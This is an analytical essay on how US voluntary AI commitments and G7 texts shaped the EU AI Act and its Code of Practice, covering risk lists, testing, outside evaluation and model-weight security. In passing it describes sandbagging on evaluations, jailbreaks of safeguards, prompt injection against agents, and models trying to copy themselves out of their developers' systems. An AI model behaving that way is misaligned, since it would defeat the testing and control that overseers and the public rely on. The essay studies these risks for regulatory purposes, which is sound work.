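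One item in the recital's list, "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", is in neither the pledge nor the G7 text. The phrase appears in the Bletchley Declaration, which the EU and the United States both signed at the British summit on AI safety on 1 November 2023. The recital therefore correctly refers to "international approaches" in the plural.

The Code follows the earlier texts more loosely. Its drafters had a legal reason to consult them, because Article 56 of the Act requires codes of practice to take international approaches into account. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from December 2024, still listed the "development, design, acquisition, and use of weapons" in the same order as the pledge. The final version reorders the list and adds to it. It also sets a higher threshold than the pledge, since the model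 must lower the barriers "significantly" and the cyberattacks must be large in scale.

### Four tests of influence

A government can borrow an idea and change every word of it, so evidence other than similar wording also matters. Four tests help to distinguish borrowing from coincidence, both for the list of risks and for the other duties.

1. **Earlier drafts.** Did the duty exist in EU drafts before July 2023? If it did, the pledges did not create it, though they may have changed its details.
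2. **Wording.** Does the EU text share distinctive phrases with the pledges? Standard terms such as "red-teaming" count for little, while shared mistakes count for a lot.
3. **Other sources.** Could the drafters have taken the idea from research, from another government or from older EU law?
4. **A record.** Does any document show someone asking for the provision, or a drafter explaining where it came from?

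The duty to assess risks did not come from the pledges. The Parliament proposed it in June 2023, before the pledges were made, and for more models than the final Act covers. The list of risks could still have come from the pledges, since Article 28b of the Parliament's draft did not mention weapons, hacking or self-replication.

The wording strongly suggests that the list came from the pledges through the G7 text. Whoever wrote the second part of recital 110 almost certainly worked from the G7 text, which shares so much with the pledges, well beyond the list of risks, that one must be based on the other, or both on a common draft. A common draft is possible because the G7 launched its Hiroshima Process in May 2023, before the pledges, and American officials took part. In that case, the wording would still have come from talks that included the United States, but the pledges would not be its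 source.

The most serious rival explanation is that everyone drew on the same safety research. In March 2023 OpenAI published a "system card", a report on the risks of its new model GPT-4. The risks that Kutterer lists from it include four of the pledge's five areas: weapons proliferation, cybersecurity, interactions with other systems, and bias. On the fifth, self-replication, Kutterer notes that researchers had discussed the danger but not observed it. European debates drew on similar material. *A law for foundation models*, an article about the AI Act on the OECD's website, mentions experts' fears that models could start a loop of self-improvement and replication, as well as evaluations in which some models had begun to deceive people.

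The research explains why the same subjects kept appearing, but not why recital 110 omits the same comma as the G7 text, or why the items on weapons and hacking have the same internal order in three documents. The two explanations are compatible. OpenAI was one of the first companies to make the pledges, which covered only new models that outperformed existing ones, including GPT-4. Most likely, research by developers and others supplied the subjects, the pledges condensed them into a short list, and that list reached the EU through the G7.

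The available documents support only part of this history. Recital 110 does not identify the international approaches it relies on, and the text alone does not show who proposed the passage during the final negotiations. The Code's second draft was more open about its sources. One of its criteria for selecting a risk was whether it was recognised in "major international frameworks and guidance". The draft gave four examples, the first of which was the G7 Code of Conduct. The others were the interim international scientific report on AI safety, a United Nations report and an OECD paper. The list did not include the White House pledges.

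The tests therefore indicate that American wording very probably reached recital 110 through the G7. However, the recital imposes no duty by itself, and the Act would have required some kind of risk assessment without it. The list gained practical force only in 2025, when the Code specified four risks that signatories must always assess. Weapons and cyber offence trace clearly back to the first pledge. Self-replication, which the pledge also listed, is now one element of loss of control. Manipulation has no direct precursor in the pledge and is closer to the G7's addition on disinformation.

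### How discrimination left the mandatory list

Bias and discrimination appear in three of the eight American pledges (those on testing, public reports and research), in the G7 Code of Conduct and in recital 110. They were also on the EU Code of Practice's list of mandatory risks for a time, but were later removed.

The European Commission published the second draft on 19 December 2024. It listed five "selected" systemic risks. Four closely resemble the final ones, and the fifth was "large-scale, illegal discrimination". The drafters' two examples were models that make important automated decisions about many people and models that pass discriminatory patterns on to the many products built with them. They excluded deliberate misuse and lawful expression.

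Their definition was weak because it attributed discrimination to a model's "propensities", its tendencies to behave in certain ways, whereas the Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to "high-impact capabilities". A tendency to favour some job applicants over others is not obviously a capability, let alone one that only the most advanced models have.

In the third draft, of March 2025, the drafters moved discrimination to an appendix of other risks for "potential consideration", which also listed privacy, child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images. Four risks stayed mandatory: cyber offence, weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The evaluation group METR soon used these four as the known unacceptable risks in its *Safety and Security Framework*, an example of a company's Framework written mainly from the third draft.

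The change meant that a signatory had to define levels of severity, including one it would consider unacceptable, for each mandatory risk but not for an optional risk it had not selected. Likewise, outside assessors had to examine only the risks the provider had identified.

### The drafters' reasons and the objections

*Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), a critique by the digital-rights group CDT, quotes the drafters as saying that the optional risks were "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws". The drafters meant the Act's rules for AI systems, EU data-protection law, and the laws on digital services and digital markets.

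CDT replies that each of these laws leaves gaps. The Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Digital Markets Act applies to designated "gatekeeper" companies and does not require them to assess risks to fundamental rights. Data-protection law applies to some models, but regulators decide which ones case by case. The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems bind the firm that makes the finished product, and that firm may be unable to correct a fault in the underlying model.

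A small software firm might use another company's model to build a tool that ranks job applicants. The firm can test the tool and change its design, but it cannot retrain the model, and under the third draft it would have learned little about the training data. If the model undervalues applicants from one ethnic group, the model's provider is best placed to find and correct the cause. The drafters' argument is stronger for harms that depend mainly on how a product works, but a bias in the model itself can affect every tool built on it, as the second draft had noted.

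Sixteen organisations and individuals, including CDT's European office, protested more broadly in a letter to the Commission, *Civil society's urgent warning* (CDT, 2025). The letter answers three arguments for the change. One, which it attributes to an explainer by the Code's chairs, is that the new list would "make the AI Act compliance as easy as possible" by following safety frameworks that many companies already used. The letter lists the nine company frameworks that the explainer cited. Eight belong to companies that had made the White House pledges (Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI), and the ninth belongs to xAI.

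The letter's signatories objected that only one of these frameworks made a serious attempt to cover human rights or child abuse material, and that Meta's and Google's left out bias and discrimination. If the signatories were right, American developers influenced the Code's list in two conflicting ways. In 2023 the developers promised the White House that they would test for bias, but their later frameworks, which the drafters chose as a model, concentrated on catastrophic dangers. On this point the explainer is better evidence of influence than any similarity of wording because it records the drafters' own reasoning, although their opponents brought it into the public debate.

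The remaining dispute was over the Act's definition of systemic risk. The drafters read the phrase "specific to the high-impact capabilities" as excluding risks that do not result from those capabilities. Critics pointed out that the same definition mentions fundamental rights, and that under recital 110 systemic risks grow with a model's reach as well as its capabilities. According to the letter that CDT co-signed, the Parliament's lead negotiators and representatives of the Spanish presidency, which had led the talks on the Act for the member states, also rejected the narrow reading in their own letter, published on 25 March 2025.

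Neither side has a decisive argument. The critics cannot ignore the word "specific", which is in an article of the Act, while the passage on reach is only in a recital. The views former negotiators expressed a year after the law passed do not bind a court either. But a very strict reading would exclude too much. In January 2024, Kutterer observed that most of the risks in GPT-4's system card had already appeared in smaller models, and asked whether the Act would ignore known risks even once they became systemic. If a risk had to be unique to the most advanced models, cyber offence might also be excluded.

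On a more moderate reading, the question is whether greater capability makes the risk worse. It plausibly does for weapons and hacking, but the answer is less clear for bias. CDT cites research in which larger models understood African-American English better but showed more prejudice against it. This is evidence that some kinds of bias can grow with scale, though a finding about one dialect doesn't establish a general rule.

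### What the final Code requires

The final Code of July 2025 partly addressed the critics' concerns. When identifying systemic risks, signatories must always include the four specified risks and must also compile their own list of risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Samwald and colleagues name non-discrimination, privacy and child abuse material among the examples that signatories "will draw upon" in compiling this list. "Discriminatory bias" also appears among the possible sources of systemic risk.

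A signatory therefore has to consider discrimination, but can still conclude that it is not a systemic risk of its model under the Act's definition, which the Code applies. If a provider's model is in hundreds of recruitment tools like the one in the example, the provider would find it hard to deny that a bias affects the EU market and spreads at scale. It could still argue that older and weaker models have the same bias, so the risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities. If that argument holds, the Code's later steps, from risk scenarios to model evaluations, do not apply to discrimination. The provider must still take those steps for biological weapons, even if it considers the danger remote.

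The American text is broader on bias and discrimination because it has no filter like the Code's. A pledging company that releases a model within the scope of the pledges has promised to give these problems "significant attention" in its adversarial testing, whether or not they are new or specific to advanced models, though no regulator enforces the promise.

The Code also does not fit well with the Act's rules on serious incidents, which cover breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. A provider might have to report a case of unlawful discrimination to the AI Office after deciding, under the Code, that it did not need to assess that risk in advance. Following the Code is not proof of compliance, so if the AI Office or a court adopted the negotiators' reading of "systemic risk", a signatory that had left discrimination out of its assessment might be in breach of Article 55.

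## Adversarial testing and outside evaluation

The Code is much stricter than the pledges about how companies test their models for dangers and what they do if the results are bad, but it allows exceptions to outside testing that the pledges do not.

### What the pledge and the Act require

In July 2023 the companies promised the White House "internal and external red-teaming of models or systems" for all major public releases within scope, including a specialised and detailed testing programme that would draw on independent experts. The text does not define a major release or an independent expert, and it sets no method, minimum duration or pass mark. This vagueness was partly justified because the science was young. The text describes safety testing as "an open area of scientific inquiry", and the companies also promised to advance research on how models reach decisions and how to make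 them harder to misuse.

The pledge also does not explicitly require testing before release, although the document's introduction mentions a duty to make products safe before the public gets them. The phrase "before their release" comes from a White House summary of the companies' testing commitment, which CNAS quotes. A company that brought in outside testers a month after launch would break the promise in the summary, but arguably not the pledge. The White House loosened the wording further in September 2023, when it asked the second group of companies to give the listed risks significant attention only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". An image-software company can reasonably skip the self-replication risk on that basis, but each company judges for itself what is relevant.

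Article 55(1)(a), which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, requires providers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". This standard rises as the science improves, whereas the pledge sets none. Providers must also conduct and document adversarial testing to identify and reduce systemic risks. Article 55(1)(b) requires them to assess and mitigate those risks and their sources, whether the risks come from developing the model, placing it on the market or using it. The timing is also a little clearer, since the European Commission's *Recital 114* states that providers should evaluate a model "in particular prior to its first placing on the market".

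The reference to "standardised protocols" is harder to apply, because standards for some kinds of testing hardly exist. AI agents are systems that carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes systematic evaluations of their reliability as limited and lacking standardisation.

### The Code's testing procedure

In the Code, Samwald and colleagues break these duties into steps. Suppose a signatory is about to release a model that is very good at programming, and the company is assessing the risk of cyberattacks. It first writes scenarios of how the harm could happen (Measure 2.2). In one, a criminal gang with moderate skills uses the model to find and exploit flaws in hospital software. To design its tests, the company then gathers information that does not depend on its own model (Measure 3.1), such as records of past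 attacks, expert interviews and evidence of what rival models can do.

The tests must be "at least state-of-the-art" (Measure 3.2), a standard that the Code's glossary places beyond "best practice", the methods that providers of such models already accept as the best. The company can choose from methods such as question sets, practical tasks, simulations, red-teaming and "human uplift" studies, which measure how much better people do a task with the model than without it. Some testing must be open-ended, so that testers can find behaviour nobody predicted.

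Measure 3.2 lists red-teaming only as an example, so a signatory could conceivably follow the measure without doing any. Another part of the Code requires attacks on a model's safeguards, but only to the extent that the company relies on those safeguards in judging the risk acceptable. Article 55 has no such limit, so a signatory whose model seemed too weak to need safeguards would still have to test it adversarially.

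The most detailed rules, in Appendix 3, concern elicitation, which means getting a model to show everything it can do. Testers can underestimate a model because they use poor prompts or tools, or because the model detects the test and deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging. Signatories must minimise both risks, for example by giving the model more computing time, better tools or extra training. At a minimum, they must match the skill of the attackers in their scenarios and the conditions in which they expect customers to use the model. In the hospital example, the gang would give the model hacking tools and let it retry for hours, so the testers must do the same rather than rely on a written quiz about hacking.

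Testing the safeguards is a separate task. If the company justifies release by saying that a filter will block the gang's requests, it must find out how well the filter withstands jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules) and fine-tuning attacks (retraining the model to remove its restraints). It must also consider how likely the filter is to become less effective.

The Code also sets expectations for testers' qualifications, access and time. The team needs both technical skill and knowledge of the risk, and the Code suggests indicators such as a relevant PhD or three years' work in the field. Testers must have adequate access to the model, including, where appropriate, its internal calculations and a version with the fewest safeguards. Without such a version, they could mistake a refusal for a lack of ability. They also need enough time, and the Code gives "at least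 20 business days" as appropriate for most risks and methods. A company can allow less if it can justify doing so, but the AI Office can compare its schedule with this benchmark.

Finally, the company combines the scenarios and test results into an estimate of how likely and how severe the harm would be (Measures 3.3 and 3.4). It can express the estimate as a probability and a sum in euros, or as a word such as "moderate". Two careful companies could reach different estimates from the same results, because the Code gives no rule for converting the number of successful attacks in a test into a probability of real-world harm.

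A signatory must complete the whole process before placing the model on the market and repeat it after certain major changes. In between, it runs lighter tests at points it sets in advance, such as a given amount of training compute. These tests do not have to meet the standards in Appendix 3.

### When outsiders must test

The first White House pledge is the firmest of the texts on outside testing because it commits companies to external red-teaming without exceptions. The European Parliament had asked for independent experts before the pledges existed, but the final Act has no article on outside testing. Recital 114 only mentions adversarial testing "as appropriate, through internal or independent external testing", which allows a company to use its own staff alone.

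The drafters of the Code went further. Their first draft, which The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models* quotes, required "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment" and suggested the AI Office itself as one possible tester. The Decoder pointed out that the Act did not provide for such audits. The final version kept the duty but added two exemptions. Under Appendix 3.5, signatories must have qualified outsiders evaluate the model for each systemic risk, in addition to their own tests, unless

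1. the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that qualifies as a reference; or
2. the company looked for qualified evaluators early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and could not appoint any.

A company that uses the second exemption must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The exemption deals with a real problem, because few people can judge whether a model would help someone make a pathogen, and fewer still have the security arrangements to make that judgement safely. But whether a company qualifies depends partly on its own behaviour, and the appendix does not cover cases where evaluators exist but turn the work down because the pay or conditions are poor.

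The Code is more precise about independence than the pledge. An outside evaluator may have no "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the signatory and must be free to reach its own conclusions. A single fee for a test would probably not make an evaluator dependent, but a small firm that earns most of its income from one developer might well fail this condition. The pledge would allow a company to use either kind of evaluator.

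### The exemption for similarly safe models

The first exemption saves companies from repeating expensive tests on models that add no danger. It works risk by risk and starts with a "safe reference model". The reference must either have been on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025 or have gone through the Code's full assessment with an acceptable result. The company must know the reference model well, as it does its own models, and must have no other reason to think the risks unacceptable. A new model then qualifies for a given risk if

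- the company foresees no materially different scenario for that risk;
- the new model scores no higher than the reference on relevant light-weight benchmarks, apart from negligible or harmless differences;
- no known difference between the models, in their design or safeguards for example, is likely to increase the risk materially.

For example, a company releases a large model in spring after a full assessment. In autumn it wants to sell a smaller version that is ten times cheaper to run and scores lower on every test of biology and hacking. It can probably skip outside testing for biological weapons, where the risk depends mainly on what the model knows. But criminals could afford to run thousands of copies of the smaller model, attacking thousands of targets at once. That is arguably a new scenario, so outsiders would have to evaluate the model for cyber offence despite its lower scores.

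The exemption has looser conditions for older reference models. A model released before July 2025 can serve as a reference even if it never went through the Code's assessment, provided the company has no reasonable grounds to consider its risks unacceptable. A company might therefore avoid outside testing of a later model by using as its reference an early model that nobody tested thoroughly.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, uses similar reasoning. It describes the model as no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, whose alignment risk (the risk that a model acts against its developer's intentions) Anthropic had rated very low, and reports no new worrying alignment properties. Anthropic was applying its own safety policy, and the comparison is not evidence that it used the EU exemption. Two months later, Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 rated the risk of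 catastrophic harm from misalignment as low instead of very low, because recent incidents had made the company less certain. A small change like this would probably not disqualify a reference model. If a reference model loses its status, the company relying on it has six months to find another or complete the tests it skipped.

### Outside researchers after release

The fourth pledge commits companies to bounties or similar rewards, though adding AI systems to an existing bug bounty programme is enough. The pledge is firmer here than the Code, whose rules on monitoring after release (Measure 3.5) include bug bounties as one of eleven example methods that signatories must take into account. Unlike the pledge, the Code gives researchers a right of access and protection from lawsuits.

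Signatories must give "an adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model on the market, its chains of thought (the written reasoning it produces before answering) and the version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories publish their criteria for choosing the evaluators. The similarly-safe exemption also applies to this requirement.

A signatory may not take legal or technical action against these evaluators for testing the model or publishing what they find. In return, the evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger public safety or use their findings to make threats, and they must follow the company's disclosure procedure. That procedure normally cannot delay publication more than 30 business days after the company learns of the findings. The company may not train its models on the test runs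 without the evaluators' permission, because that would be an easy way to make a model pass the same test next time.

The protection covers only evaluators who receive access under this measure. A student who finds a jailbreak with an ordinary account still depends on the company's terms of use for protection. The measure also lets the company decide how many evaluators are enough, although the AI Office could object to a very low number.

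### What happens after a bad result

The pledges do not specify what a company should do if testing reveals a serious danger. A company could find such a danger, publish the result, release the model anyway and still keep its promises on testing and reporting.

For each specified risk, a signatory of the Code must define measurable tiers in its Framework based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the current model has not reached (Measure 4.1). In the hospital example, one tier might be the ability to break into a well-defended network without human help. The company must also describe the safeguards it would need once a model reached that tier.

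The company then applies these limits with a safety margin. If the limit is five successes in ten practice break-ins and the model achieves four, the company must consider whether attackers with better tools could achieve a fifth, whether the model will improve after the test, and whether someone will get around the safeguards before concluding that the model is below the limit.

If the risk is unacceptable, the company may not go ahead with developing, releasing or using the model until the risk is acceptable (Measure 4.2). It must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess the risk again. Under Commitment 5, the safeguards must withstand attack and suit the way the company releases the model. A filter on the company's servers, for instance, has no effect on a model that people download and run themselves. Other safeguards include removing dangerous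 material from the training data, teaching the model to refuse, and giving vetted customers access first.

The main weakness is that each company sets its own tiers. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, acknowledges this but argues that fixing the tiers beforehand stops companies from adjusting their tolerance at release. This is only partly true, since signatories can revise their Frameworks. But they must explain each revision and show it to the AI Office within five business days, so there would be a record if a company raised its limit just before a launch.

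Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 shows how difficult these judgements can be. In the copy titled *Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic treats the model as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons ("CB-1" in its own policy), but below "CB-2", which concerns new ones. It calls this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and says that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. The Code's safety margin is meant to cover such doubt, but the Code does not say how large the margin should be.

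### Company frameworks and the Seoul commitments

Neither the pledges nor the Parliament's draft contained tiers or a rule against proceeding. The closest precedents are AI companies' own safety frameworks. Anthropic published its first in September 2023, two months after the pledges, and OpenAI followed in December. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, many of which had made the White House pledges, promised to publish such frameworks. The companies said they would set thresholds for intolerable risk and would not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below those thresholds.

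Prović (2025) writes in *From Code to Compliance* that the Code's Framework mirrors the policies that OpenAI, Anthropic and others already had, but is more specific. Prović also includes the Seoul commitments in the international consensus on which the Code builds. Prović works at the AI Office, so is well placed to know but not neutral. The explainer by the Code's chairs cited nine company frameworks, which also suggests that the Code drew on company policies. The drafters could have taken the general idea of criteria for acceptable risk from other industries, which have long used them. Tiers defined by a model's capabilities are more distinctive, and the companies were already using them.

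Developers therefore probably influenced this part of the Code more through their frameworks and the Seoul commitments than through the pledges. But CSET concluded in July 2025 that the Code went far beyond what the industry was doing. It reported that recent reviews had found thresholds for acceptable risk almost universally undefined, more than a year after companies promised them in Seoul. One review found that fewer than half of the firms it examined reported substantive tests for capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as biological terrorism.

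### How Anthropic tested its models in 2026

Anthropic made the pledges and signed the Code, and its recent system cards show how a leading developer combines internal and external tests. In its June 2026 card, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 was far better than Claude Opus 4.8 at tasks such as developing exploits. Fable 5, the version on general sale, did only about as well as Opus 4.8, because filters detected cyber use and passed the work to that older model. Fable 5's safety in this area therefore depended heavily on the filters, and both Anthropic's staff and outsiders tested them by attacking them.

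ITPro's *Anthropic just launched Claude Fable 5* quotes Anthropic as saying that a bug bounty with over 1,000 hours of testing found no universal jailbreak, meaning a single technique that defeats the safeguards across many kinds of request. Outside red-teaming firms also failed to find one. This is good evidence that the safeguards are hard to break in general, but it does not rule out jailbreaks that work for only one kind of request.

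Developers now test agents as well as chatbots. A June 2026 card by Anthropic covers malicious use of its coding agent, influence campaigns run by agents, and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. The company tested for prompt injection with external red-teamers, a live bug bounty and attackers who adapted to its defences. For Fable 5.1 in September, the evaluation group METR ran external tests, and its findings agreed with Anthropic's view that the model posed a low risk of automating AI research.

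Outside testers can also lose access. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, the UK's AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5 but did not get to test Mythos 5.1 before release. Anthropic had paused some external cyber evaluations after an incident caused partly by failures in security controls and in the model's behaviour. eWeek found no clear explanation for why the two models were treated differently. Neither the pledge nor the Code entitles any particular institute to test a model, so a company can turn one away and still comply by using others. The incident also gives companies a legitimate reason for caution, because a realistic test of a model that can hack may do damage.

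Companies write their own system cards, and readers can check only part of them. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, compares the June card with earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It assesses how transparent and verifiable the cards are but does not test the models.

### Does the method work for agents?

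The Code takes agents into account. The European Commission points out that the chapter treats autonomy, long-term planning and access to tools as sources of risk, and that tests must reflect how people will use the model. A company that expects customers to turn its model into an agent must therefore test it with the kinds of tools those agents would use. The Commission calls its thinking on agents preliminary.

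Existing tests may not be good enough for this. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025), which maps AI benchmarks onto the Act's requirements, argues that current benchmarks largely ignore how a model's autonomy and setting affect its risks. Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) tried to fill part of the gap in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*. They took 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks, sorted them under the Code's four specified risks and ran them on 18 models. They altered each item in four ways, for example by changing its wording or framing, and also placed it in a simulated workplace with documents, earlier messages and pressure to finish a task.

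Safety scores fell by 14 to 37 points when the researchers counted each model's worst response to an item instead of its average. Part of that drop is arithmetic, since the worst of five results can never be above their average. A model that behaves safely in four versions of a test and fails the fifth scores 80% on average and zero at worst. The worst case still matters, because an attacker can keep rephrasing a request until one version works. A human checker judged that 83% of the sampled alterations tested the same harm as the original, so some of the lower scores may come from alterations that tested something else. The drop also combines the effects of rewording and the simulated workplace, so it does not measure the effect of agents alone.

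Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, call the Code's approach comparatively comprehensive but find two main weaknesses. First, outside evaluations happen only at set intervals, so they may miss misuse that develops slowly. Second, most of the safeguards work best against a single harmful request, such as a question about making a weapon. A hijacked agent that gives advice on money or health could stay helpful in every exchange while gradually steering a person toward bad decisions, and a filter that checks one message at a time would miss this.

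The second criticism is stronger than the first. Under the Code, outsiders can keep studying a model after its release, and signatories must monitor it for as long as it is on the market. Better filters could examine a whole conversation, but an attacker can also divide a task among several agents or accounts, each of which appears harmless. The Code mentions ways to make groups of agents safer, such as identifying the agents and monitoring incidents, but only as examples that a company may choose.

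The Code requires a signatory that runs its own agent to monitor the model inside that product. But when another firm builds the agent, that firm chooses the tools and permissions, and the model's provider may know little about them. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that risk management for agents therefore has to continue where people use them, however thoroughly the provider tests its model.

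## Cybersecurity and the protection of model weights

Tests and filters protect the public only while the developer controls the model. A thief who copies the weights can run the model on other machines, retrain it to remove its restraints and bypass any filter on the developer's servers. The third White House pledge and the EU rules both require protection against such theft. The pledge treats the weights as company property, whereas the EU rules focus on the danger to the public. The Code also describes the attackers a company must withstand, in terms drawn more from an American research report than from the pledges.

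### Why the weights matter most

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American non-profit research organisation RAND, compares the cost of training a model with the cost of running a stolen copy. Training reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a stolen copy costs an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens. The thief also needs the model's architecture, but may be able to infer it from the weights. According to RAND, at least one leading model, and arguably two, have leaked irreversibly. It cites press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024.

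Weights are easier to defend than a developer's other secrets. An engineer can memorise an architecture, but a frontier model's weights take up terabytes, and few people need to read the whole file. If the weights fill one terabyte (10¹² bytes) and the only connection out of the secure system carries 100 kilobytes (10⁵ bytes) per second, copying them takes 10⁷ seconds, or almost four months. At 100 megabytes per second, it takes less than three hours. For this reason, both RAND's recommendations and the Code include limits on output rates.

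### What the pledge and the Act protect

The companies pledged to the White House that they would treat the unreleased weights of the models covered as "core intellectual property". They would give access only to people whose jobs require it, run a programme to detect insider threats, and store and use the weights in an "appropriately secure environment". The pledge does not specify which kinds of attacker the companies should defend against or what level of security they should reach. Its only standard, which applies to the insider programme, is the protection a company gives its most valuable trade secrets, so a company that protects those poorly could protect its weights just as poorly. Outside reviewers later gave the companies low scores for weight security.

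Companies already want to keep their weights from competitors, which may explain why the White House accepted so little detail. But a theft can harm the public far more than the company. An old model that earns almost nothing could still help someone attack a hospital. RAND similarly warns against leaving security strategy entirely to a company whose responsibilities extend beyond its own finances.

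Article 55(1)(d) covers both the systemic-risk model and its physical infrastructure. Recital 115 lists the dangers to consider: accidental leaks, unauthorised releases, circumvention of safety measures, cyberattacks, unauthorised access and theft. It suggests securing model weights, algorithms, servers and data sets. "Circumvention of safety measures" goes beyond theft and could include jailbreaks, which the Code addresses mainly under its safety commitment.

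The European Parliament had already voted for appropriate cybersecurity in June 2023, so the pledge did not create this duty. The recital's wording is closest to the sixth action in the G7 Code of Conduct and did not come from the pledge. Both texts list weights, algorithms, servers and data sets in that order, recommend "operational security measures for information security", and call for protection "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks involved". The G7's "technical and institutional solutions" became "technical and established solutions" in the recital, which looks like an editing slip.

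Almost none of the language that the recital on security shares with the G7 text is in the White House's third pledge. The G7 copied other phrases from the pledge, including those on insider threats and trade secrets, but the recital leaves them out. Its security wording can therefore be traced only to the G7, whereas the wording of recital 110's list of risks can be traced through the G7 to the White House.

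### The Security Goal

The drafters of the Code had to give the word "adequate" a practical meaning. Under Commitment 6 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, a signatory first writes a Security Goal, which specifies the attackers its defences must stop. It must always include two groups:

- **Non-state outsiders.** These attackers are roughly as capable as ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. They already have major hacking infrastructure but no access to the company.
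- **Insiders.** The definition covers disgruntled employees, senior managers, industrial spies who have taken jobs at the company, and AI models that try to copy themselves out. It also covers accidental leaks.

The signatory must add any other attackers it expects, given its models' current and future capabilities. The minimum does not include foreign intelligence services. RAND cites an estimate that North Korea invests $400 million to $800 million in cyber operations, hundreds of times the budget of the outside attacker described in the Code.

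A company with one of the world's best models could hardly claim that no government would want to steal it. But if the company includes governments in its Security Goal, it has to be able to stop them, and perhaps no company can. RAND notes that American intelligence agencies, Google and Microsoft have all suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security. The rule therefore gives companies a reason to understate how capable their likely attackers are. Companies must describe their Security Goal in the Model Report, so the AI Office can challenge an implausible choice.

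There is a reasonable case for a minimum standard that requires protection only against attackers less capable than states. The experts RAND consulted agreed much more closely about what those attackers can do than about what states can do, so a regulator could judge more reliably whether a company had met the lower standard.

### How the company meets its goal

Appendix 4 of the Code pairs each security objective with a standard measure. A signatory can use a different measure that achieves the same objective if it justifies the choice in its Model Report.

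A signatory must run background checks on employees and contractors who might gain access to unreleased weights, to guard against infiltration by, for example, a criminal group. Anyone who passes these checks still needs explicit authorisation to access the weights. The company enforces this with multi-factor authentication and reviews authorisations at least every six months. Most staff can use the model only through a hardened interface, for example one that limits the rate of output.

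If someone copies the weights to a personal laptop, the storage system should raise an alert. The security team can consult an internal registry of every device and location that holds a copy. A stolen disk would be of little use to a thief, because the company must encrypt stored weights to at least 256-bit security, as appropriate, and keep the keys on a Trusted Platform Module, a chip that protects them. While the model runs, the decrypted weights may exist only in memory that loses its contents when the power goes off. Where appropriate, the company also uses confidential computing, which isolates the weights in a protected area of the hardware.

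The standard measure for models that might try to copy themselves to outside systems is a sandbox, such as a virtual machine, that isolates the code they run. The company also checks its training data for signs of tampering, because an insider might sabotage a model instead of stealing it.

These rules can slow the outside testing that the Code also requires. Each outside evaluator with deep access to a model adds a risk of leaks. The Code therefore requires evaluators to have their own security procedures, and it preserves the company's duty to run background checks.

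The security measures apply until the company publishes the weights or securely deletes them, and the company may phase in the measures as a model becomes more capable. Commitment 6 does not prohibit publishing the weights, but the company must first conclude that the model's systemic risks are acceptable. In practice, the measures also have to apply worldwide, because a copy stolen outside the EU is as dangerous to Europeans as one stolen within it.

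### The exemption for weaker models

A model is exempt from Commitment 6 of the Code if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. A thief would gain little by stealing it. The exemption covers more models as open models improve, so a closed model that needed strong protection at launch may be exempt two years later.

The text does not explain how to compare capabilities. A closed model might be worse than an open one at mathematics and general knowledge but better at designing pathogens. Read literally, "inferior" could mean worse overall, which would leave a dangerous model unprotected. But the Code requires signatories to read every measure in light of the aim of reducing systemic risk, which supports exempting a closed model only if it is weaker in the abilities that create the risk.

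The exemption also has limited legal effect because Article 55(1)(d) contains no such exception. A signatory that relies on the exemption may still have to persuade the AI Office that its protection is adequate. The third pledge has no equivalent exemption, which fits its commercial logic, since a company's weights can be valuable property even when someone else gives away a better model.

### RAND's security levels and the drafting of the Code

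RAND interviewed 32 experts, catalogued 38 ways to steal weights and sorted attackers into five classes. For each class it defined a security level that would probably stop them:

1. amateurs;
2. professionals making opportunistic or moderate efforts;
3. criminal syndicates and insiders;
4. leading state-backed groups in their standard operations;
5. the most capable states in their top-priority operations.

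RAND compares the strongest class to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art.

In March 2025, the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), by Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, required signatories to meet the third of these levels, "at least the RAND SL3 security goal", or an equivalent. If they foresaw attackers of the fourth class, they had to research and implement stronger defences. The drafters explained that they set the required result and presented the individual measures as examples because people had criticised the second draft as too prescriptive.

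The final version of the Code no longer uses RAND's security level as the standard, but it still describes attackers much as RAND does. RAND describes them by their funding, expertise, workforce, infrastructure and existing access to the target, and the Code's definition of an outside attacker specifies all five. RAND also put insiders in the same class as criminal syndicates, because defending against either takes a similar investment, and the Code requires protection against both. The Code now cites the RAND report only as an example of guidance that signatories can compare their measures with in the Model Report.

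The treatment of individual measures changed more. RAND's levels are cumulative, so level 3 includes everything in levels 1 and 2.

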